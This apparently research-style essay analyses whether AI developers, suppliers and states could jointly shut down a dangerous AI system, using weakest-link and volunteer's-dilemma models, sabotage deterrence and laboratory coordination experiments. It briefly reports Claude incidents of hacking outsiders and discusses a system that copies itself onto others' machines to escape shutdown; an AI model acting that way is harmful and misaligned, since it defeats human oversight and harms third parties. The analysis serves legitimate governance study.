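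METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR expects the pace could increase further by default. Anthropic invited the review but withheld much of the supporting detail from publication, so others can't fully check the finding. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the speed-up might show competitors how to go faster. If so, a leading developer's discoveries are part of the danger, because they can spread to others even if the developer doesn't intend it.

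The finding makes it hard to treat a leading developer as a minor contributor to the total risk. It does not settle whether Anthropic should stop, since Anthropic's rivals may be speeding up just as much.

### Who counts as careful

Any of the five developers, including the least careful, may sincerely believe that it is more careful than its rivals. Each knows its own precautions in detail but its competitors' mostly from what they publish, so even an honest comparison is unreliable.

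Anthropic's policy includes some checks on this. If the company concludes that industry-wide risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals pose the same dangers anyway, it must publish an analysis of how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. These checks would make an unfounded comparison harder to defend, though Anthropic still writes the first draft.

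Anthropic's record gives reasons for both confidence and doubt. Amodei points out that the company held back its Mythos models from general release for months in 2026, and probably lost much of its lead, so that companies could first fix their security. But Anthropic also wrote to the US Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later withdrew that claim, and Amodei agrees that it could have handled the matter better. Mowshowitz sees no explanation for Amodei's confidence that Anthropic would notice if it could no longer build AI safely, and would then stop.

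Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. Only the worry about authoritarian states disappears if everyone stops. A developer that refuses to stop alone only because of that worry would join a general shutdown, but one that relies on the other two reasons might still refuse and become a holdout itself.

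Olle Häggström, a longstanding critic of the race to superintelligence, thinks Anthropic should stop. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe course is to stop the car. Anthropic later promised that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on improving future ones. In response, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. His comparison fits if the danger comes from the developer's own system. If it comes from the systems of all five developers, stopping one is not enough, because everyone is still exposed to the other four.

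But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose that five developers all believe the danger is serious, would welcome a general shutdown, and accept the argument against stopping alone. Each carries on because the others will, and each is right about the others. By accepting the argument, they help bring about the behavior it assumes. A developer that sincerely accepts it can avoid adding to the problem by announcing in advance what evidence about its rivals would lead it to stop. If they carry on, the promise doesn't require it to stop. Anthropic has made promises of this kind about delaying development and deployment, but they don't mention switching off a system that is already running.

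## The view that other actors can stop the least cautious one

A developer depends on its suppliers and on a state that permits its work, and a refusal from one of them may be enough to stop its system. People who hold this view therefore think it is wrong to treat shutdown as a pure minimum over developers alone, in which the least cautious one decides the outcome. The weakest-link calculations assume that each actor controls only its own system, and a developer that won't stop alone likewise treats its rivals' conduct as fixed.

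### Chains of supporters

Call a developer, together with everyone whose cooperation its system needs, a *chain*. As in the earlier example of developers that each rent from a cloud provider, a dangerous system runs if at least one chain is complete, meaning that all its members agree. With r = 1 for a party that agrees to continue and 0 for one that refuses, the outcome is

max over all chains of (min of r within each chain).

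Each chain is as bold as its most cautious member, and the boldest chain decides.

The table assumes that there are five chains and that each party independently agrees to continue with probability 0.6.

| Five chains, each made up of | Chance that a dangerous system runs |
|---|---|
| a developer alone | 99% |
| a developer and two supporters of its own | 70% |
| a developer, one supporter of its own and one that all five share | 54% |

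A chain of three is complete 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so all five chains are broken 30% of the time. If the chains share a supporter, the dangerous system needs that supporter's consent, which it gets 60% of the time, and at least one complete pair among the other members, which it has 89% of the time.

Shared supporters matter more as the number of developers grows. With twenty chains of three separate parties, the chance that a dangerous system runs goes back up to 99%. If all twenty share one supporter, the chance cannot exceed 60%. A state is a shared supporter of every developer on its territory, but not of those abroad. If three of the five developers answer to one government and two to another, and each developer also needs its own supplier, the chance is 64%.

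The protection shrinks if a developer can replace a supporter that refuses. If each of the two supporters in a chain has two possible substitutes that are just as likely to agree, the chance that a dangerous system keeps running rises from 70% to 98%. The protection also shrinks if the members of a chain think alike. A cloud provider, for example, may side with a developer because it earns money from the developer and may have invested in it. If supporters always went along with their developer, the chance would be 99% again, however long the chains were.

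Some supporters, such as chipmakers, can also refuse to sell more but can't take back what they have delivered. An AI system needs electricity and computing every hour it runs, so an electricity supplier or a cloud provider can still stop it after it has started. These suppliers are therefore more useful for shutting down a system than for the slower work of keeping new competitors out.

### What a single veto gets wrong

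Outsiders whose refusal can stop a system are also spoilers, in Bostrom and colleagues' sense, but they block running instead of shutdown. The curse then leads to safe systems being stopped too often. If the actors' estimates have a spread of 1, five actors who can each stop a system worth +1 wrongly stop it 58% of the time, the same rate at which five actors who can each run a system worth −1 wrongly run it.

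Arrangements between these extremes do much better. The table shows what happens if a given number of refusals out of five is enough to stop a system.

| Refusals needed | System worth +1 wrongly stops | System worth −1 wrongly runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

The best number of refusals to require before stopping a system depends on how much worse it is to run a dangerous system than to stop a good one. If good and dangerous systems are equally common, requiring three refusals is best when the two mistakes are about equally bad, and requiring two is best when running a dangerous system is between about 5 and 150 times as bad. A single veto, which causes more false alarms, is best only when the ratio is above about 150. Someone who thinks the danger is extinction may well put the ratio that high.

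Chains strike a good balance between wrongly running a system and wrongly stopping it, though nobody designed them to. With five chains of three separate parties, a system worth −1 wrongly runs 2% of the time and one worth +1 wrongly stops 1% of the time. If all five chains share one supporter, the first figure barely changes but the second rises to 16%, because that supporter can stop the system alone. So a chokepoint (a supplier or state that everybody depends on) helps most when the separate parties are too willing to continue, and mostly stops good systems when they are already careful.

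Those figures depend on the assumption that errors are independent. That assumption is optimistic because the people at a cloud company who judge a model's danger probably rely on the developer's own tests.

### Waiting for someone else to act

Stopping the system may also harm the party that does it. A provider that cuts off a customer loses revenue and may face a lawsuit, and a state that sabotages another's data centre may face retaliation. Everyone who fears the system gains if one party acts, but each would prefer that another did. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*.

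In his game each of N players can pay a cost c to secure a benefit b for all. One volunteer is enough, and a second wastes the money. Volunteering gives b − c for certain. Waiting gives b unless nobody else acts, so if each player stays out with probability q, waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)). Players are willing to randomise when these are equal, which happens at

q^(N−1) = c/b.

The chance that nobody acts is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

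| Number of actors | Chance that each acts, c/b = ¼ | Nobody acts, c/b = ¼ | Nobody acts, c/b = ⅘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 64% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 76% |
| 20 | 7% | 23% | 79% |

The more actors there are who could stop the system, the less likely it is that any of them will. This effect levels off, because the chance that nobody acts never exceeds c/b, the loss from acting divided by the benefit of stopping the system. The size of that loss matters much more than the number of actors. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes from the same game that raising the damage from inaction makes action more likely. If the benefit of stopping the system were four times as large, five actors would all fail to act only 3% of the time. The paper also finds that the problem persists among close relatives, so actors who care about one another's welfare can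 still wait for someone else to act.

People are less reluctant to volunteer than Diekmann's players are. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to everyone but one unlucky member. The first person to volunteer gave up a small sum, and the unlucky member received $10 less that sum. Some subjects volunteered at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who wants to be the one who helps. When helping was anonymous, 22% did so at a cost of $1 and 15% at a cost of $4. Naming the helpers publicly raised these shares to 36% and 19%.

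Even if only 15% of people are eager volunteers, a group of five has a 56% chance of including at least one, and a group of twenty has a 96% chance. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers can overcome free-riding unless the task needs widespread participation. An ordinary shutdown falls under that exception because all the developers must stop, but breaking a holdout's chain may need only one volunteer. However, cutting off a major customer, let alone attacking another country, demands far more than giving up $4 in a laboratory, and the share of eager volunteers was already lower at $4 than at $1.

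A modest burden on whoever stops a system has the advantage of discouraging false alarms. If five actors each stop a system only when they think its harm exceeds 1, the chance that they wrongly stop a system worth +1 falls from 58% to 11%. The chance that they fail to stop a system worth −1 is 3%, provided that none of them waits for the others.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A developer's own government can usually order it to stop. Outsiders have a harder time when the actor that refuses to stop is a state or has a state's backing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addresses that case. They call their proposal *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance,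 and knowing this would deter every state from trying. They argue that a rival's project threatens other states whether the rival controls the resulting system or loses control of it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a series of escalating steps a state could take against a rival, from cyberattacks to tampering with the rival's models and, in the extreme, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of sabotage alone could be enough if it led countries to police themselves. Sabotage has precedents, including the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks by the United States on the programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea. These don't show that sabotage works reliably, since North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

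The formula for risk tolerance shows how much damage a state must threaten to deter a developer. The near-bankrupt developer from the earlier example gains 11 if all goes well and loses 99 in a catastrophe, so at a 5% risk it expects to gain 5.5 by running its system. Sabotage that works half the time and only switches the system off would halve that gain, but the developer would still expect to benefit from running it. To deter the developer, sabotage must also cause it extra damage. If sabotage succeeds 90% of the time, an extra loss of about 0.6 is enough. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the extra loss has to exceed 22, twice what the developer could win. A state with poor intelligence or weak cyber capabilities must therefore threaten something far more destructive, which makes a war more likely.

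Mazarr, an expert at RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is credible. He points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to strike. A state that finished its system before being struck could use it to prevent a strike, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

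The lack of a threshold also troubles people sympathetic to this view. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries in an international moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where he works, examines the conditions that deterrence needs. It assumes that outsiders can recognise some level of AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent the development of something more capable.

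AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two ways monitoring can fail. A state may miss a rival's advance, or it may mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. The second error is likely to be common if real breaches of the limit are rare. If a rival breaches the limit in 2% of years, and intelligence services detect 90% of breaches but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years, then 73% of alarms are false. A state that struck at every alarm would usually be attacking a project that had stayed within the limit.

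The consequences of a mistaken strike depend on how it is carried out. *Against racing to AGI* argues that well-defended projects, perhaps with AI systems fixing their own security flaws, could become hard to sabotage quietly. States would then be left with missiles, and one state might risk nuclear war by firing at a data centre it wrongly believed held its rival's most advanced system. Katzke and Futerman add that the option of a non-nuclear attack could make a first strike more likely, because the attacker might expect the war to stay limited.

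Deterrence also requires a good deal of agreement. According to the same critique of racing, states will hold back only if they believe that their rivals regard advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or a route to dominance, and will act on that belief. A government that does not understand this will carry on and be surprised when its rivals attack. Deterrence therefore works better on a holdout that knows what the others fear than on one that continues because it thinks the danger is imaginary.

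In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of deterrence that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If so, the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy, and the useful question is how to make the situation more stable. This fairly answers people who think rejecting the doctrine would remove the temptation to sabotage, but it doesn't make a holdout easier to detect.

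Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects powerful AI to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that would justify a preventive war. He also wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, so that nobody could gain by striking first. These measures might well make war less likely, but they would also give up the power to stop a holdout from outside, since a worried neighbour could not disable data centres protected in this way.

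### Withholding chips and cloud services

Refusing to supply a holdout carries much less risk of war than attacking it. Withholding supplies also works on companies and smaller states that no one would attack. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that governments should prepare the means for a coordinated halt before they need one, and outlines technical measures that could restrict the development and deployment of dangerous systems.

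How well this works depends on the length of the holdout's chain. Training a leading model involves many suppliers, but someone running a finished model on their own machines may need only electricity, and a utility can't tell from a meter reading what a computer is doing. If there are five chains of three parties each, and one of them shrinks to a single party like this, the chance that a dangerous system runs rises from 70% to 85%. If the model's weights are public or stolen, the chain doesn't include the developer either.

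*Against racing to AGI* predicts the same tendency for training. Better algorithms and hardware don't depend on any particular data centre, and as people learn to spread training over many sites, developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without big data centres. The paper concludes that deterrence could slow AI for a while but not halt it permanently. This applies equally to supply restrictions. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to find safer methods.

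One advantage of restrictions over sabotage is that the supplier does not need to know where the holdout is. A chipmaker that checks every buyer, or a cloud company that limits what any customer may run, constrains holdouts it has never heard of. These restrictions also burden ordinary customers, and the burden grows as the dangerous system needs less hardware, because the limit must then cover more harmless uses.

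### Cooling the planet and warming it again

Climate policy offers a case in which others can undo the least cautious actor's decision. If any country can cool the planet alone by spraying sulfate particles, as in the earlier example, the one that wants the most cooling may set the temperature for everyone. Economists call this country the *free-driver*. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, ask what changes if other countries can reverse the cooling by neutralising the particles or releasing warming agents, though neither technique exists yet.

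In the model, two countries prefer different temperatures. Each bears two losses, one proportional to the square of the gap between the actual temperature and the one it prefers, and the other to the square of its own intervention. The countries can act separately, agree to cool together by the amount that is best for both combined, or agree on a moratorium in which neither intervenes.

The diagrams in Heyen and colleagues' paper use an average desired cooling of 2°C. With the same values, if one country wants 2.8°C of cooling and the other wants 1.2°C, and nobody can reverse the cooling, the first cools the planet by about 1.9°C and the second does nothing. If the cooling can be reversed, the first cools by 2.4°C and the second warms by 0.8°C. Both spend more than before and end up worse off. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash. The first country would gladly sign a treaty to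 cool together, but the second does better in the clash, where it pays for only a small intervention.

A larger disagreement can lead two countries to accept a moratorium. If one wants 4.5°C of cooling and the other wants half a degree of warming, the first acting alone would cool the planet by 3°C. If the second can reverse the cooling, a clash would mean 5.8°C of cooling against 4.2°C of warming. Both would accept a moratorium to avoid that waste, though the first would rather cool jointly and the second would rather do nothing. Heyen and colleagues assume that countries do nothing when they disagree in this way. In this example, the moratorium is slightly worse for the two countries taken together than letting the first cool the planet unopposed.

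In the model, the power to undo a decision therefore always ends the free-driver's control once the countries disagree enough, but whether this helps depends on what replaces that control. In the case of AI, the holdout negotiates if it would lose more from a contest of sabotage than from a compromise. It fights on if the disagreement is small enough that its opponent doesn't mind fighting. The AI case is harder because states may not know each other's preferences, and a state that sabotages a data centre may not find out whether it stopped the right system. The countries in the model know each other's preferences and can all measure the temperature.

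### When a small holdout does only small harm

The pure minimum might be the wrong rule even if nobody can stop the holdout. In 1993, Richard Cornes proposed a *weaker-link* rule, an intermediate rule between summation and the pure minimum. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, think that goods following a weaker-link rule are more common than goods following the pure minimum. Their examples include pest control, protection against computer viruses and the enforcement of treaties against smuggling. A farmer who sprays thoroughly loses some, but not all, of the benefit if the neighbours don't.

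Cornes and Hartley write the whole family as one formula,

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + … + β_N g_N^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where g is an actor's contribution and β is its weight. With ρ at 1 this is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The table takes ρ at ½ for the weaker-link case. Weights add up to 1, everyone but the holdout contributes 1, and the holdout contributes nothing. A weight might stand for an actor's share of all the computing power that runs dangerous systems.

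| Rule | Protection left, holdout's weight 2% | Protection left, holdout's weight 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 98% | 80% |
| Weaker-link | 96% | 64% |
| Weakest-link | 0% | 0% |

Under the weaker-link rule a holdout does more damage than its size suggests, but a small one still does little. (This depends on ρ being above zero. At any negative value, a contribution of nothing reduces the total to nothing, as under the pure minimum.)

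The rule also changes the incentives. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two players can each contribute a unit at a cost of 2. One unit is worth 3 to each player, and a second unit from the other player raises this to 4. A player should contribute if its partner contributes nothing, because it gains 3 at a cost of 2. If the partner has already contributed, the player should hold back, because a second unit gains it only 1 at the same cost. A cautious developer in this position would have good reason to stop alone, which it would not have under the pure minimum. But its rivals would have a reason to leave the stopping to it, so the free-riding that the shutdown game had removed would return. Arce and Sandler note that both players would be better off if each contributed two units.

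Which rule applies depends on how the harm comes about. If a system can copy itself onto other people's machines and keep running, or can help someone release a contagious pathogen, one careless operator, however small, may be enough to cause the harm. The rule is then close to a pure minimum, in which the least cautious operator determines the outcome. Harm from fraud, cyberattacks and a gradual loss of human influence over institutions grows with the number of systems in use and the work they do, so shutting down four-fifths of that activity might prevent roughly four-fifths of the harm. Mazarr expects the main danger to accumulate in this way, through a series of serious but separate incidents.

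Some dangers may have a threshold. If a system becomes dangerous only when thousands of copies work together, a holdout can create the danger on its own only if it has enough chips to run that many. Restricting chip supply suits this case well because suppliers only have to keep each holdout below the threshold, without finding every machine.

Outside intervention is least useful against a system that can copy itself to other machines. Once it has spread, cutting power to the original data centre leaves the copies running, each on a machine whose owner may not know it is there. Suppliers and states could stop such a system only before it spread, when the evidence of danger would probably be weaker and a false alarm harder to rule out.

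## What experiments show about group size and differing preferences

The models make different predictions about what happens when a sixth or a twentieth actor becomes able to run a dangerous AI system, and about which differences between actors matter.

| Model | More actors | Wider differences between actors |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | A holdout becomes almost certain | A holdout becomes likelier if the average actor wants to stop |
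| Actors who correct for the rule | The chance that a dangerous system runs levels off | Differences in risk tolerance still produce holdouts |
| Shutdown game | Each actor has to trust the others more | One firm holdout, or the suspicion of one, can undo the rest |
| Polborn's race | The danger falls beyond two players, if the boldest is no bolder than before | The danger rises with the boldest player's stake |

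Economists have tested parts of these models in the laboratory, mostly with students who play for a few dollars. The main experiments on group size give every player the same payoffs, so they show the effect of group size when everyone has the same reason to hold out.

### Group size when everyone wants the same thing

In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, subjects who moved in turn behaved much as theory predicts under all three aggregation rules. Subjects who chose at the same time matched the predictions only partly. Developers that can't see inside one another's data centres are more like this second group.

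The best-known experiment on large groups is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort, and earns in dollars

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone picks) − 0.10 × (own number).

If everybody picks 7, each player earns $1.30, and if everybody picks 1, each earns $0.70. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns only $0.10. Moving from 1 to 7 costs a player $0.60 and returns $1.20 if all the others also pick 7, so this is the shutdown game with a c/B of 0.5 and some choices in between. By the earlier formula, a player choosing between 1 and 7 needs to be just over 50% sure that its partner will pick 7 in a pair, and 95% sure of each of the others in a group of fifteen.

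Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds without talking. In all seven sessions, at least one person picked 1 in every round after the third. Of 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from these and similar experiments, and the table shows where groups stood in the fifth round.

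| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Success falls more steeply with group size than it would if players made mistakes independently. If each player had a 93% chance of sticking to 7 regardless of the others, 86% of pairs would succeed, as would 80% of groups of three, 64% of groups of six and about a third of groups of fifteen. In the experiments, 18% of groups of three succeeded, and no larger group did. Players in large groups seem to expect someone to choose a low number, so they choose low themselves, and those who don't soon drop to the group's lowest number. Larger groups therefore do even worse than the simple weakest-link formula predicts, at least when people can't talk.

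Familiarity between players also matters. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a critical survey of these experiments, point out that pairs reached the best outcome only if the same two people kept playing together, and not if partners were redrawn from a pool of strangers. So a sixth developer might cause trouble partly because it is new to the others.

Van Huyck and his co-authors also tried removing the cost of effort, so that picking 7 was free. Large groups then moved quickly to 7. In four of six sessions they had reached the best outcome by the time the cost was restored, but coordination then collapsed again. Coordinating when effort was free did not help groups coordinate once it was costly, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that developers who share safety research will find it easier to shut down together later.

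Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They cite experiments in which groups did better because the best outcome paid more, because effort cost less, or because players had more rounds and could move in smaller steps. In one two-player stag hunt, a player could take 800 for certain or try for 1,000, which required the partner to try too. Trying makes sense only for a player who is more than 80% sure that the partner will also try. Coordination failure was widespread when players couldn't communicate, remained common when only one could send a message, and disappeared when both could.

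Their argument is good evidence that the payoffs in the 1990 game were harsh. It is weaker evidence about large groups, because the two-way messages passed between two people, and Weber notes that larger groups still find coordination difficult when they can communicate. For AI, the difference between one-way and two-way messages may matter more than the optimism, because a developer that publishes its own conditions for stopping is sending a one-way message.

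The rule also matters. In a 1991 game by the same experimenters, nine players were paid according to the middle number chosen instead of the lowest, and groups mostly stayed at the initial middle number rather than sliding to the bottom. That fits the earlier point that a majority decision depends on the middle of a group, while a shutdown depends on its most extreme member. But Devetag and Ortmann warn against comparing the two games too closely, because the 1991 version also penalized large departures from the middle much more severely.

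### Letting a group grow slowly

Weber asked how many large organisations manage to coordinate well when fifteen students can't, and his answer was that they start small. In each of his sessions, two of twelve students played the same game for several rounds, and then the others joined, almost always one at a time, until all twelve were playing. The newcomers had seen every earlier result in nine sessions, but in three they had waited in another room and knew none of the results.

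Five ordinary groups of twelve, which Weber ran for comparison, all fell to 1. Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history, three were still at 7 when the twelfth member joined, three had dropped to 1, and three were in between. All three groups with uninformed newcomers were at 1 by the time they had eight members. The sample is small, and if each group counts as one observation, the difference between the groups that grew and the ordinary ones is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

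The lowest number still fell mostly when groups grew, with 24 of 34 drops coming in a round when somebody joined. One group came to expect this, and its members lowered their choices by one whenever a newcomer arrived. In a companion experiment, Weber let subjects acting as managers decide how fast to expand their groups. All four expanded too fast, and the lowest number fell. Two then started again more slowly and reached twelve members with lowest numbers of 6 and 7.

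This suggests that how a group reaches a given size matters, which none of the models in the table accounts for. Two leading developers could agree to shut down under stated conditions, keep to the agreement for a year and then admit a third. But the number of actors can also jump, because a developer that publishes a model's weights adds thousands of potential holdouts within hours, and nobody can add them to the group one by one.

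Large groups can also coordinate efficiently when people can choose whom they play with. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* found that large, successful groups emerged in most of its laboratory communities when players could leave a group or merge with another. Small groups with high standards formed first and won over doubtful players. In other experiments, players who could pick their partners excluded anyone who made little effort, and the excluded players learned to make more effort.

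Exclusion works in these games because an outsider's low effort no longer harms the group. AI developers who exclude a holdout from their agreement can still be harmed by its system. They could cut it off from customers, chips or research, which may be enough to change its mind, depending on what it needs from them.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in van Huyck's game know the exact payoffs, but evidence about a dangerous AI system is unlikely to be so clear. Experimenters in Vienna studied this kind of uncertainty with groups of ten students, giving each student 20 tokens. Everyone in a group lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. The weakest-link version required every student to contribute at least 15 tokens, while the summation version required the group to contribute 150 in total. Before contributing, the students made nonbinding statements to one another about how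 much they intended to give.

With a known threshold, nine of ten weakest-link groups succeeded, compared with six of ten summation groups. When the threshold could fall anywhere between 10 and 20 tokens per person, the average chance of success dropped to 15% under the weakest-link rule. Under summation it was 50%, not a statistically significant change from the known-threshold result. Even with a much narrower range of 14 to 16 tokens, the weakest-link groups' chance of success fell to 46%.

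Average contributions hardly changed, and the harm came from the few people who contributed least. With the wide range, 5% of the students in the weakest-link version gave nothing. If each member has a 5% chance of giving nothing, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one such person. Under summation, others could make up for them. The students all had the same payoffs and information, so the uncertainty created differences in behaviour that differing interests could not explain.

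Pledges helped most when the threshold was known, raising the weakest-link success rate from 30% to 90%. When the threshold could fall anywhere in the wide range, they raised it from 2% to 15%. This comparison assumes that students didn't learn from the first round, which had no pledges. That assumption is reasonable because they got no feedback on that round.

*On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* found that uncertainty did the same kind of harm. Groups always provided the public good when they knew the threshold, and contributions were more erratic when they didn't. Provision was worst when players didn't know even the odds of where the threshold lay. AI developers are in that position, since nobody can give them reliable odds for the level of capability at which a system becomes uncontrollable. These results support the idea that clear evidence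 would make a shutdown much easier, and suggest that ambiguous tests like those Anthropic has encountered are an obstacle to joint action generally.

### Whether people correct for the rule

None of those games gives players private evidence about the danger, so they can't show whether people allow for the possibility that their own evidence is misleading, but laboratory jury experiments can. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, compared majority and unanimity rules for conviction in groups of three or six, some of which discussed the case before voting. When conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. Similarly, an AI developer might stop its system despite favourable results from its own tests because it suspects that others have evidence of danger.

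The theory also predicts how often actors should override a favourable result. If private results are right 75% of the time, an actor in the mixed equilibrium does so 30% of the time in a group of three and 64% of the time in a group of six. The experimenters describe their subjects' behaviour as roughly consistent with the theory, which is evidence against the view that ordinary people can't reason this way.

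A few actors who don't reason this way are enough to bring the curse back. In the earlier example of fifteen actors, a dangerous system runs 43% of the time if all of them correct for the curse and 99% if none does. If twelve correct for it and three act only on their own tests, the figure is 73%. The twelve could compensate by being even more cautious if they knew about the three. A jury experiment can show that a large fraction of people adjust, but for shutdown the fraction who don't matters more.

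The jurors also knew how many others were voting. In *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, uncertainty about the number of players changed subjects' behaviour more than private uncertainty about the payoffs did. These games model situations like speculative attacks on a currency, so the result may not apply directly to AI developers. But developers also need to know roughly how many others there are before they can correct for a rule that lets the least cautious one decide.

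### When participants want different outcomes

The clearest laboratory evidence on differing preferences comes from a climate study, *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020). It tested the free-driver prediction that whoever wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. The experiment used 144 undergraduates in Bologna and did not mention the climate. Teams of two students chose how many units to produce, and each team had a preferred total of 2, 6 or 10. A team lost 4 points for each unit it produced and 10 points for each unit by which the total missed its preference. A team that preferred 10 therefore gained by producing more whenever the total was below 10, and the other teams had no way to reduce the total.

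In groups of six teams, two with each preference, the average total was 9.8, while the best total for the group would have been 6. The teams that wanted 10 produced 86% of the total and earned about 65% more than the teams that wanted 2. The group earned 82% of what it could have.

The same students had first played in pairs of teams, and there too the total was close to what the more ambitious team wanted. This separates the effect of group size from that of the most ambitious team. A pair whose teams wanted 2 and 6 should end up at 6, while every group of six teams included some that wanted 10. The larger groups went further because they included more extreme preferences, as the model of the unilateralist's curse would predict. Here, though, nobody was making a mistake. Everyone knew what each total was worth to everyone else, so more information would not have changed the result.

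Abatayo and colleagues then let half the students produce negative units, so that a team could undo what others had done. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but the total was exactly 6 in only 4% of rounds. It was zero or below in 23% of rounds and 15 or more in 16%. Groups of six earned 34% of what they could have, compared with the 67% that theory had predicted. Even the teams that wanted 2 earned 33 points a round instead of 70, though the power to undo production might have been expected to protect them.

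Most of the loss came from teams misjudging one another. Teams held back from the extreme choices that theory recommends, apparently to avoid an escalation, and this made their choices hard for the others to predict. Groups of six lost 44% of their potential earnings by missing the best total, while pairs lost only 8%. So the number of actors mattered a great deal once they could reverse actions, though it hadn't mattered much when they couldn't.

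This result suggests that whether suppliers and states can restrain a holdout may depend on who holds the power to intervene. If several states can each sabotage a data centre but don't know what the others plan, they might do too much or nothing. The analogy is loose, because a team in Bologna could overshoot in either direction, while an AI system is either running or not. The teams also couldn't talk to one another, and the experimenters think communication would probably have helped. Each version of the experiment had only six groups of six.

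### What the laboratory leaves out

The sums in these experiments were small. The best outcome in Weber's game paid 90 cents a round, and the students in Bologna took home about €20 for two hours. Higher stakes would not necessarily make people behave better. The ratio of what an actor loses by stopping to what it gains from a general shutdown probably matters more than the amount of money. That ratio was fixed at 0.5 in the classic games, but it is 0.19 for the cautious developer in the earlier example, at a 5% risk of catastrophe. In a group of fifteen such developers, each would need to be 89% sure that each of the others would stop, compared with 95% in the laboratory. The classic games may therefore exaggerate how hard a shutdown is for actors who all have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe. They also leave out any developer that would lose more by stopping than it would gain from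 a general shutdown.

The effect of repetition is harder to judge. Over ten rounds, students can learn to trust a partner, and a pair that starts badly can recover. Large groups learn over the same rounds that somebody will let them down. Neither kind of learning can happen if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. A laboratory group that fails loses a little money and plays again, so its members have no reason to be especially careful in the first round.

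Unlike students, the people who run AI companies and governments have lawyers, shareholders, long experience of their rivals and reasons to care about their reputations. Some of this should help, since pairs who knew each other did well. Abatayo and colleagues used two-person teams because teams generally decide more rationally than individuals, but the misjudgements still happened.

These games don't test Polborn's claim that a race becomes safer with more players. Coordination falls from two players to fifteen in van Huyck's minimum-effort game, but this doesn't contradict Polborn, because a player who departs from the others in that game only loses money, whereas in a race it gets ahead. Abatayo's experiment doesn't contradict him either, because nobody in it wins a prize. If an industry's members had reasons both to match and to outdo one another, growth could make an agreement harder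 to reach while giving each member less reason to take extra risks without one.

### An experiment that could separate the views

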